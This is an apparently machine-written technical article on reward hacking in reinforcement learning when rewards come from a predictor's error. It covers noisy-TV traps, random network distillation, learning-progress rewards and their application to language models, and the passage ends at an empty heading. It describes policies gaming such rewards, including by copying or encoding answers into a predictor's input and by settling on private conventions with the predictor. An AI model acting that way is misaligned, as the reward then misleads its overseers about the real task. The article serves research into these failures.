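# Reward hacking when language models are rewarded through a predictor or its prediction error

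## How a predictor's error becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. When the policy is a language model, it reads a prompt and writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward is usually a single number for the whole output. Many policies write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

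The reward can come from people who rate outputs, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Other methods use a predictor, a model whose accuracy or error becomes the reward. The target is what the predictor has to predict, such as the next token of a document, the answer to a question, a user's reply, or an activation (one of the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). The predictor can be a separate model or the policy itself. These rewards avoid the cost of labeling, because the prediction can be scored against the target once the target is known.

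They are also open to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between the true objective, which training never observes, and the proxy reward that stands in for it. Hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because once the policy samples a high-scoring output by chance, the next update makes that output more likely.

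### From a score to an update

A common way to turn rewards into updates is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives, the policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output *i* with reward r_i receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

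The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. Suppose four outputs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because they depend only on differences within the group. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that rewards of 0.002, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.006 produce the same advantages as the original four. A checker that returns only right or wrong cannot produce differences that small, but a prediction error is continuous and routinely does, so GRPO can make large updates based on differences that mean very little.

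The usual objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The penalty discourages outputs that the reference model is very unlikely to produce. But it depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it penalizes a move towards better reasoning as much as an equally large move towards an exploit.

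### The two parts of a prediction error

A text predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The standard measure of its error is the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the predictor gave that outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and 0 if it was certain of it. Language models are trained to minimize the average log-loss over the tokens of a corpus.

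One identity about log-loss explains much of what goes wrong with these rewards. Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y, given what the predictor has seen, and let q(y) be the probability the predictor gives it. Averaged over many draws,

expected log-loss = Σ p(y) · log₂[1/q(y)]

Now write 1/q(y) as 1/p(y) multiplied by p(y)/q(y). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expression splits:

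expected log-loss = Σ p(y) · log₂[1/p(y)] + Σ p(y) · log₂[p(y)/q(y)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the target. It does not contain the predictor's q, so improving the predictor cannot change it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's, the same measure that the KL penalty applies to a policy and its reference. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) states the identity for language models and concludes that even the best possible predictor has a loss equal to the entropy. Learning can therefore reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which is the noise floor. Work on uncertainty, including *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which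 comes from noise in the data, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge.

A loss reading gives only the sum of the data's entropy and the predictor's own error. A coin that lands heads 24% of the time has an entropy of about 0.8 bits, so a perfect predictor of that coin and a poor predictor of some simple pattern can both show a loss of 0.8. Separating entropy from error takes extra information, which is hard to get for language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the loss of ever larger models and estimated the data's entropy from the level at which each curve would flatten. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the estimate was about 3.1 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For natural language, they could not get a meaningful estimate even with the largest models of the time.

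The floor also depends on the context the predictor is given. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) show that the entropy of the next token falls as the preceding context grows. They fitted this decline with a power law whose exponent was about 0.33 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. Majumdar divides the floor into a part that more context could remove, for example by supplying a missing fact or an unstated preference, and a part that no context could remove, because the "correct" output has no determinate value. More training data and larger models don't reduce either part.

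Limited computing power can also keep a predictor from learning structure that is present in the data. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The string has no more entropy than the seed, so by the identity nearly all of a predictor's loss on it is divergence and ought to be learnable. In practice it is not. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output looks truly random to any observer that lacks the seed and has realistic computing limits. The identity still holds exactly, but treating the divergence as what a predictor will learn assumes that the predictor has enough capacity to learn it. For a real predictor, the noise floor also includes any structure it can never learn.

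### Four rewards

Designers have built rewards from this error in four main ways.

- A **surprise reward** rises with the prediction error. In its simplest form it is the log-loss itself.
- A **predictability reward** rises as the error falls, for instance the log-loss with its sign reversed.
- **Learning progress** is the fall in the predictor's error as it trains: the loss before an update minus the loss after it.
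- **Information gain** is the fall in the error when the predictor also reads something the policy wrote. The error without the policy's text is the baseline, and the reward is the baseline minus the error with the text.

Surprise and learning progress are the oldest of these rewards. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) dates his reward for prediction error to 1990 and his reward for improvements in the predictor to 1991. Both came from work on artificial curiosity, which tries to make an agent explore when its task offers little reward. Surveys still group them together, although they can lead a policy to opposite behaviors. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), for example, lists both under curiosity.

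Suppose a policy can choose which of three texts the predictor reads. The first repeats a single symbol, the second follows a rule that the predictor does not yet know but can learn, and the third is a record of fair coin flips. The figures below are illustrative losses in bits per symbol. The loss after training is for fresh text from the same source, because a large enough predictor could memorise any particular string, including the coin flips.

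| Text | Loss now | Loss after training | Surprise reward | Predictability reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable rule | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fair coin flips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A policy that maximises surprise chooses the coin flips, where the whole bit of loss is entropy, and one that maximises predictability chooses the constant string. The predictor has nothing to learn from either. Only a reward for learning progress leads the policy to the rule. Schmidhuber made the same point about agents with cameras. He counted both always sitting in the dark and facing a screen of white noise as boring, because the agent's predictions cannot improve in either case. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) cites examples from reinforcement learning in which an agent rewarded for accurate prediction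 may sit in front of a blank wall for ever, and one rewarded for error gets stuck watching a "noisy TV".

The table has no column for information gain because the gain depends on what the policy writes. A note that explains the rule could lower the predictor's loss from 0.8 to 0.1 without any training, a gain of 0.7. A note about the constant string gains nothing. For the coin flips, no note written beforehand can help on average, but a policy that has seen the flips can copy them into its note and lower the loss from 1.0 to 0. This is the largest gain of the three, even though the note gives the predictor nothing it could use on the next set of flips.

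The term "information gain" also has an older use, which causes confusion. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use "Bayesian information gain" for how much an observation reveals about how the environment works. They prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, the expected surprise reward equals this quantity plus the entropy of the environment's noise. This is the identity above, averaged over all the environments that are still possible given the evidence so far. One of their rewards is closer to information gain in the sense of a fall in error, because it compares the predictor's errors on later observations with and without a given observation in its context.

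### Who controls the target, the input and the predictor

The exploits available to a policy depend on the formula and on who controls the parts around it. It is usually enough to know who chooses or influences the target, who writes the predictor's input, and who trains the predictor. The exploits described here follow from the definitions alone, and whether they have occurred in training runs varies by reward.

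If the target is the next paragraph of a published book that the designers picked, the policy can't make it easier to predict or noisier. But if the policy picks the book, or if the target is a user's reply to something the policy has just said, the policy can change the target's entropy. A policy rewarded for predictability could ask questions that everyone answers the same way, while one rewarded for surprise could provoke replies that nobody could foresee.

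Control of the predictor's input matters most when the reward is information gain. The identity implies that a policy that knows only what the predictor already knows cannot lower the entropy of the target. It can lower only the divergence, by carrying out reasoning that the predictor would not have managed alone, which is usually what the designers want. A policy that has seen the target, or has any private clue to it, can also lower the entropy. Some of this is legitimate, such as passing on a relevant fact, but copying the answer into the input, or encoding it in a form that the predictor happens to decode, lowers the loss in the same way and earns the same reward.

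A frozen predictor rules out rewarding learning progress, because its error on a given text never changes. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists continual updating of the predictor as a defining ingredient of the curiosity tradition, since the reward in that tradition comes from the system's improvement. A frozen predictor also keeps its blind spots, and the policy has all of its training to find them. Training the predictor on the policy's outputs may close some of those gaps, but it also allows the two models to settle on conventions that no one else can read. This is a version of what Wang and colleagues call evaluator–policy co-adaptation, in which the two sides often stabilise blind spots instead of removing them. When the policy is its own predictor, a single update changes both, and the policy can reduce its error by narrowing what it writes.

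### How this differs from a preference reward model

The learned reward most readers will know is the preference reward model, which is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback. During training, it is a predictor. People compare two responses to a prompt and say which they prefer. The model scores each response, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. The model's loss is the log-loss on people's choices.

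The policy's training does not use that loss. Its reward is the predictor's score, an estimate of how highly people would rate the output, and nobody checks each score against a real rating. The policy can therefore gain reward by finding outputs that the predictor overrates. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and certain kinds of formatting, surface features that reliably went with approval in the training data.

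A policy can exploit a predictor's mistakes as well as a preference model's, especially where the policy writes the predictor's input. A perfect preference model would return the rating that people would really give, leaving only the raters' own errors. But even a perfect predictor, with q equal to p, would have a loss of one bit on every fair coin flip and zero on every constant string. The surprise reward would still be highest for coin flips and the predictability reward for constant strings, while learning progress would be zero everywhere.

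## Rewarding surprise, and why agents settle on noise

Designers reward surprise when the task alone gives an agent too little to learn from. In a maze where the only reward is at the exit, for example, an agent moving at random may never receive it. A bonus for prediction error encourages the agent to explore. The agent trains a predictor on its own experience, so the predictor does badly in places the agent has rarely visited, and the bonus draws the agent there. As the predictions for a place improve, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on.

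The bonus fades only where the predictor can learn. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Schmidhuber's original error-based reward soon had problems in random environments, and that he proposed rewarding reductions in error instead. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. Static on a TV screen never becomes predictable, so the bonus stays high and the agent has no reason to leave.

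### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to solve the problem by changing what the predictor has to predict. Their example is an agent watching leaves in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent that earns a bonus for errors in predicted pixels can keep earning it by watching the leaves, even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the predictor to cover only what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as another driver's car.

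Their method trains three networks together. When the agent takes action a and the image changes from s to s′, the following happens:

1. An encoder φ turns each image into a short vector of features.
2. An inverse model reads φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder too, so the encoder learns to keep whatever reveals the action and has no incentive to keep anything else.
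3. A forward model reads φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives a reward of (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η sets the size of the bonus.

Squared error stands in for log-loss here. The two agree, up to constants, when the predictor's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method on a 3-D navigation task built on the game Doom, in which the agent starts about 270 steps from its goal. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels solved the task without the noise but did much worse with it.

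This is good evidence that the features filter out background noise. But the noise was always on the screen and the agent's actions did not affect it, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would go looking for noise.

### The television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran that experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents on curiosity alone across dozens of games and simulations. They had not seen noise trap any agents in the games, so they built an environment where it could.

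The environment was a 3-D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested both inverse-dynamics features and random features, which come from an encoder that keeps its random starting weights. With either type, the television drastically slowed learning, though in some runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the television severely delays learning than that it prevents it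 permanently, and the agent also had a task reward drawing it away from the screen.

Random features are not designed to exclude the television. Inverse-dynamics features are meant to exclude anything irrelevant to the agent, but the remote control makes the picture relevant, because a change of channel is evidence that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect a change of channel only if different pictures produce different features. The features therefore have to include some information about the picture, and the forward model has to predict that information even though it is random.

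Agents have also found noise that researchers did not add. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car around mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity drove in and out of the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite, because neither the new bank positions nor the explosions were predictable. The game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the agents covered sharply less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes a milder case in a game with very similar rooms, where agents mistook the noise from creatures that blink or move at random for novelty.

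### Random network distillation

Another approach is to ask the predictor a question whose answer contains no randomness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes of a high prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the target may be random, the predictor may lack the information or the capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find a good solution. Only the shortage of examples indicates novelty. Their method removes randomness and lack of capacity from the list:

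1. Create a target network f with random weights and never train it.
2. Feed it the agent's current observation x, which gives a vector f(x).
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce f(x) on the observations the agent collects.
4. Reward the agent with the squared difference between the two outputs, divided by a running measure of how much the bonuses vary, which keeps their scale steady.

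The vector f(x) has no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same vector, so the target's entropy given the observation is zero. The error is high for unfamiliar observations because the predictor has not trained on anything like them. The method worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents consistently found more than half of the rooms without any game reward. When the game reward was added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

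This removes the noise from the target but not from the predictor's input. A television with ten channels soon becomes familiar, but one that shows a new picture every time keeps producing observations the predictor has never seen. Lidayan and colleagues call this the "infinite TV problem". They add that the method can neglect places that look familiar but behave in new ways, because it never predicts what happens next.

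Experiments support the worry about endless novelty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with photographs from a standard image collection. Agents using random network distillation and agents using inverse-dynamics features both got stuck on this action. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) built a small maze where choosing to do nothing covered the view with random pixels. Random network distillation did much worse there than it did without the noise.

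### Noise-seeking as reward hacking

Lidayan and colleagues treat all of this as a form of reward hacking. They define the value of information as the extra reward an ideal learner could expect to earn because of what it has observed so far. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, but watching static doesn't help the learner earn more reward. An error bonus works when errors are a good guide to valuable information, but noise produces errors without providing any such information.

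They demonstrated the problem in a corridor of eight states with a task reward at the far end. In two states near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between those two states, so no predictor could be right more than half the time. When the curiosity bonus was large enough, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost none of the task reward. Unlike the agents in the nine-room maze that eventually reached the goal, these agents settled on watching TV.

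The proposed repair builds on potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

bonus for moving from s to s′ = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the television has a potential of 0.8, the rest of the maze has 0.1, and γ is 0.95. Turning to the television gives a reward of 0.66, each further step of watching gives −0.04, and turning away gives about −0.7. Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the starting potential and the discounted final one. An agent therefore can't accumulate reward by continuing to watch, and it loses roughly as much by looking away as it gained by looking.

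Lidayan and colleagues show that using the current prediction error as the potential is safe only in meta-reinforcement learning, where training selects a whole learning algorithm and scores it over its lifetime. Ordinary training scores episodes of limited length, and the potential at the end of an episode does not cancel. If that potential is the prediction error, a policy earns extra reward by finishing each episode in front of the television, where the error is high.

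For ordinary training, they split curiosity into two potentials. The first is the error on the current state of a model held fixed during each episode, which encourages visits to unfamiliar states. The second is the best accuracy the predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. This can only rise and has an upper limit, so it eventually levels off and no longer affects which policy is best. In the corridor, the agent found the real reward sooner with both potentials than with no bonus, and it did not settle on the television.

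However, the corridor is a weak test of how useful the bonus is, because Lidayan and colleagues wrote the fixed model's errors by hand, small near the start and large further along, so the potential pointed towards the reward. The mathematical guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. In another of their experiments, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, a shaping term based only on the car's current position preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning. The guarantee is also of little use for agents that explore with no task reward, since every policy is then equally good at the task.

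### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the error as the reward but try to remove the part that comes from noise. Their predictor outputs two numbers for each part of the next observation, a best guess and a variance, which is the squared error it expects its guess to have. The reward is

average over the observation of (squared error − η · predicted variance)

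The predictor learns the variance by minimising

squared error / (2 · variance) + (λ/2) · log(variance)

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for being wrong but adds a penalty through the logarithm. When λ is 1, the best variance to predict equals the average squared error. If η is also 1, noise that the predictor has learned to expect earns the agent nothing on average. The Mario and Space Invaders runs used an η of 2, so by the same formula familiar noise would reduce the agent's reward.

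In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, the researchers gave the agent an action that filled about half of its next observation with random values. Ordinary curious agents then visited far fewer states, while agents with the corrected reward were almost unaffected. The corrected agents also outperformed all the alternatives in Mario and Space Invaders when the noise trap was present. Without the trap, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better, because the corrected agents were predicting raw pixels. In Bank Heist, adding the variance estimate to inverse-dynamics curiosity helped the agent escape the loop and cover more of the maze, but it scored poorly.

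The weakness of this correction is that the formula for the best variance includes every error the predictor currently makes, whether it comes from noise or from something the predictor hasn't learned yet. The correction works to the extent that the variance estimate stays low in new places, so that unfamiliar events still produce more error than expected. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate the two sources of error cleanly, and that variance estimates can be unreliable far from the training data, where an agent that explores well spends its time.

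### Absorbing the noise in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise by rewarding the agent for outcomes its model cannot explain in hindsight. In their example, you bet on six in a hidden dice roll and lose. You could not have predicted the loss, but you can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which fully explains the loss. Someone who did not know the rules could not explain it even afterwards.

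After each step, a network called the generator looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and writes a vector z. A second network, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the outcome from the state, the action and z. Its error forms one part of the reward. On its own this would fail, because the generator could copy the whole outcome into z and the error would always be zero. The second part of the reward therefore measures how strongly z depends on the state and action:

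reward = (1/λ) · reconstruction error + log [ p(z | state, action) / p(z) ]

The two networks train to make this quantity small, while the agent seeks steps where it is large. Anything in z that was predictable from the state and action would show up as a dependence on them, so z should end up containing only the random part. In the dice game, z would contain the roll but not the rules. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes, even in a random environment, provided the networks can represent the solution and training finds it.

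They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity algorithm that predicts learned features of future observations. In the maze where doing nothing produced random pixels, the original algorithm did nothing endlessly. The hindsight version explored as well as it had without noise. It also coped with obstacles that moved at random and with noise that appeared regardless of the agent's actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added randomness by sometimes making the game repeat the agent's previous action. With this randomness and no game reward, the original algorithm made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. The two did equally well without the added randomness.

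These are the strongest results of any remedy here, although the maze and Montezuma experiments used three runs per condition and a broader test on ten Atari games used one. Jarrett and colleagues report much higher scores for the hindsight version in Bank Heist, and they treat score as a proxy for exploration. That result is harder to interpret because Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an agent caught in the game's trap could score highly. The number of rooms found in Montezuma's Revenge measures exploration more directly.

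### Surprise bonuses for text

All of these experiments used games, simulated worlds or images. The claims below about language models are based on the formulas, not on training results.

Every token a language model writes is an action, so if the predictor's target is the policy's own text, the policy controls how random that target is. Inverse-dynamics features would not filter out this randomness, because they would have to preserve information about the actions, and here the actions are the text. Random network distillation would not solve the problem either, because the policy could keep producing unfamiliar strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless.

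It is possible to work out how far a surprise bonus would push a policy in the simplest case. Suppose training adds a bonus of β times the log-loss that a frozen reference model assigns to the output y, along with the usual KL penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the same reference model. The policy then maximises the average of

task reward(y) − β · log ref(y) − κ · log [ π(y) / ref(y) ]

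where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the whole output. The policy that maximises this has

π(y) proportional to ref(y)^(1 − β/κ) · exp(task reward(y) / κ)

With β at zero, this is the standard result for training with a KL penalty. As β grows, the exponent on ref(y) shrinks, and so do the differences between likely and unlikely outputs. When β equals κ, the reference model no longer influences the policy. When β is larger than κ, the policy favors the outputs that are least likely under the reference model.

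Flattening has a large effect because there are so many unlikely outputs. Take a one-token output where the reference gives one sensible word a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among 10,000 odd ones. If the task reward is the same for all of them, the odd words' total share becomes:

| Surprise bonus as a fraction of the KL weight (β/κ) | Share of outputs that are odd words |
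|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

So a KL penalty stronger than the bonus does not by itself keep the text sensible, but the task reward can. If the sensible word earns 1, the odd words earn 0 and κ is 0.1, the last factor in the formula is about 22,000 times larger for the sensible word, and even with β/κ at 0.5 the odd words fall to roughly 0.15% of outputs. But this only works for text that the task reward checks. If a program checks only the final answer, strange wording in the chain of thought does not lower the task reward unless it makes the answer worse.

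Even when the predictor is trained on the policy's outputs, the policy can still earn the bonus by varying its wording at random. As the predictor learns to model those outputs, its only remaining loss is the entropy of the policy's text, so the bonus becomes a reward for entropy.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs, which makes the size of the bonus harder to control. When every output in a group gets the same task reward, only the bonus separates them. If all of them are wrong, for example, the update favours the most surprising wrong answer, however small β is.

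Potential-based shaping would fail in the opposite way, by removing the incentive to explore along with the incentive to write noise. If γ is 1 and the potential is zero after the last token, the shaping terms for a whole output add up to minus the potential of the prompt. Every output in the group has the same prompt, so GRPO subtracts the bonus out when it scores whole outputs.

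## Rewarding learning progress

A learning-progress reward pays the policy for the fall in the predictor's loss during training. The old loss and the new one both contain the source's entropy, so the subtraction removes it. If p is the source's true distribution and an update changes the predictor from q_old to q_new, then, averaged over fresh data,

expected learning progress = KL(p‖q_old) − KL(p‖q_new)

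Once the predictor has learned the source, both divergences are zero for a constant string or fair coin flips, so neither source yields any reward on average. A biased coin yields a little reward at first, while the predictor learns the odds, and then stops.

The formula also limits the total reward a policy can get from one source. If the divergence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.3, and their sum is the starting divergence minus the final one. Divergence can't go below zero, so the total can't exceed the starting divergence, however often the policy returns to that source. The limit holds only on average and for a single source, and only if the reward is negative whenever the predictor gets worse.

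### From compression to skill

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives a one-step version of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement. This version is the error on the latest observation before a training step minus the error on the same observation afterwards.

Schmidhuber's later work describes the same idea as compression. A predictor that gives an outcome probability q can encode it in about log₂(1/q) bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes an agent that maximises the compression progress it expects over its remaining life. In 2008, he listed the bits saved in encoding the data as one measure of progress. If 1,000 symbols take 800 bits before training and 100 afterwards, the saving is 700 bits. A fair count also includes the size of the predictor,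 because a predictor that memorises 1,000 coin flips has only moved those bits into its weights.

Researchers have also applied the idea to skills. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) cites Kaplan and Oudeyer's 2007 work on the role of learning progress in human curiosity, where progress means getting better at reaching one's own goals. A success rate then replaces the loss. The relevant quantity is how much further practice would help, but nobody can measure that in advance, so most methods use recent improvement instead.

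### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a learning-progress reward for agents in games and mazes. It works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. A queue stores the most recent situations, actions and errors.
3. At regular intervals the dynamics model trains on the agent's experience. A second network, the error model, trains on the queue, whose errors all date from before the update. It learns how wrong the previous dynamics model would have been in a given situation.
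4. The agent's reward is the error model's estimate of the old error minus the new model's actual error on the next observation.

The dynamics model has not yet trained on that observation, so memorising it can't produce a reward. When the agent watches static, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a constant times the Bayesian information gain, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality guarantees only that learning a lot earns a large reward. Ruling out reward hacking would require the reverse guarantee, that a large reward always reflects a lot of learning.

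Taking the logarithm could also keep rewarding the model for a scene it already predicts almost perfectly, because a fall in error from 0.1 to 0.01 earns the same reward as a fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001. This didn't happen in a simple test with images of handwritten digits, where the rewards for an unchanging image and for a random one both reached zero after about 150 steps. The variance-based correction of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and gave more reward to the random images in the meantime.

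Learning Progress Monitoring did best where there was noise. In a 3-D maze with 2,176 reachable states, it visited 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph, more than any rival in both cases. A rival did best without noise. In a version of the hill-climbing car task without noise, four of the six rivals covered 82% to 91% of the state space, compared with 76.5% for Learning Progress Monitoring. With a noise action available, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest average, 67% against 61% for the next best, but its results varied so much over five runs that the lead is uncertain.

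### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward. After each update, it adds up the fall in error on every observation the agent has made so far. Computing this directly would mean running the predictor over the whole history at every step, but the sum simplifies if late rewards count as much as early ones. Each observation then contributes its error when the agent makes it minus its error at the end of training. For example, if the error on an observation starts at 6 and later updates bring it down to 4, 3 and finally 1, the falls add up to 6 minus 1, or 5.

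Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a small network called the critic estimates it:

1. The predictor, here called the world model, makes a prediction and the method records its error.
2. The world model trains on the observation.
3. The method measures the error on the same observation again, and the critic trains to predict this second error.
4. The agent's reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

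This is closer to a surprise reward minus an estimated noise floor than to a measure of progress made. It rewards the agent in advance for what the world model could still learn.

Bhaskara and Wang tested it on a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The pictures in the left half are fixed, while those in the right half are random on every visit. The best possible prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, for the whole picture. The agent started on the random side and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five seeds, and the share of late steps that the agent spent in those cells.

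| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (raw prediction error) | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
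| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The neural critic came close to the version with the true floor, and its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of 7.07 by step 400. But time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. The bonus for rarely visited cells kept the agent there longer than random movement did, but left more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang also point out that random movement is unusually effective on an open grid with learnable cells next to the start. They have not yet tried the method in larger environments.

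One-step learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang blame the noise in an estimate that rests on a single observation. A short calculation suggests another cause, which is that the model is re-tested on the example it has just trained on. Suppose a training step moves a prediction 10% of the way towards the picture the agent has just seen. The error on that picture then falls by 10%, whether or not the picture will ever appear again. The measured progress is a tenth of the prediction error, so the agent keeps earning about 0.7 per visit on random cells. Bhaskara and Wang's optimiser doesn't move predictions by a fixed fraction, so the proportion won't be exact, but the same bias turns the progress reward back into a surprise reward. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids this by testing on an observation the model hasn't trained on.

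### When noise looks like progress

Fresh data removes that bias but leaves sampling luck. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a predictor that knows this. Its loss is 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails, with an average of 0.47 and a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1) × (3.32 − 0.15) ≈ 0.95 bits

The average loss over 25 flips has a standard deviation of 0.95/√25, or 0.19 bits, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits. The measured progress is therefore typically about a quarter of a bit in either direction, even though the predictor has nothing left to learn.

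If the reward can be negative, these errors average out and only make training noisier. But some designers set negative rewards to zero. Bhaskara and Wang do this both for one-step progress and for their own method, reasoning that the true value can't be negative. For the coin, a reward that counts only improvements averages 0.27 × 0.40, or about 0.11 bits, even when the predictor learns nothing. A reward for the absolute size of the change averages twice that. Cutting the 0.11 bits to 0.01 would take batches of about 2,900 flips. Real progress shrinks as the predictor approaches the noise floor, while this false progress stays the same, so late in training it can make up most of the reward.

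The grid was an easy test in this respect. A world model that predicts 0.5 for every random pixel is wrong by exactly 0.5 on each, whichever colour appears, so its error is 7.07 every time. A fair coin also gives the same loss, 1 bit, on every flip. When some outcomes are rarer than others, as with a biased coin or words in text, the loss varies even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

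Testing the old and new predictors on the same fresh batch would remove most of the luck. If the predictor hadn't changed, the two losses would be identical. Hou and colleagues considered keeping the old model but chose to estimate its average error instead. They show that a comparison with one old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Their reward compares an average old error with a single new one, so the luck in the new observation remains.

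### Endless easy lessons

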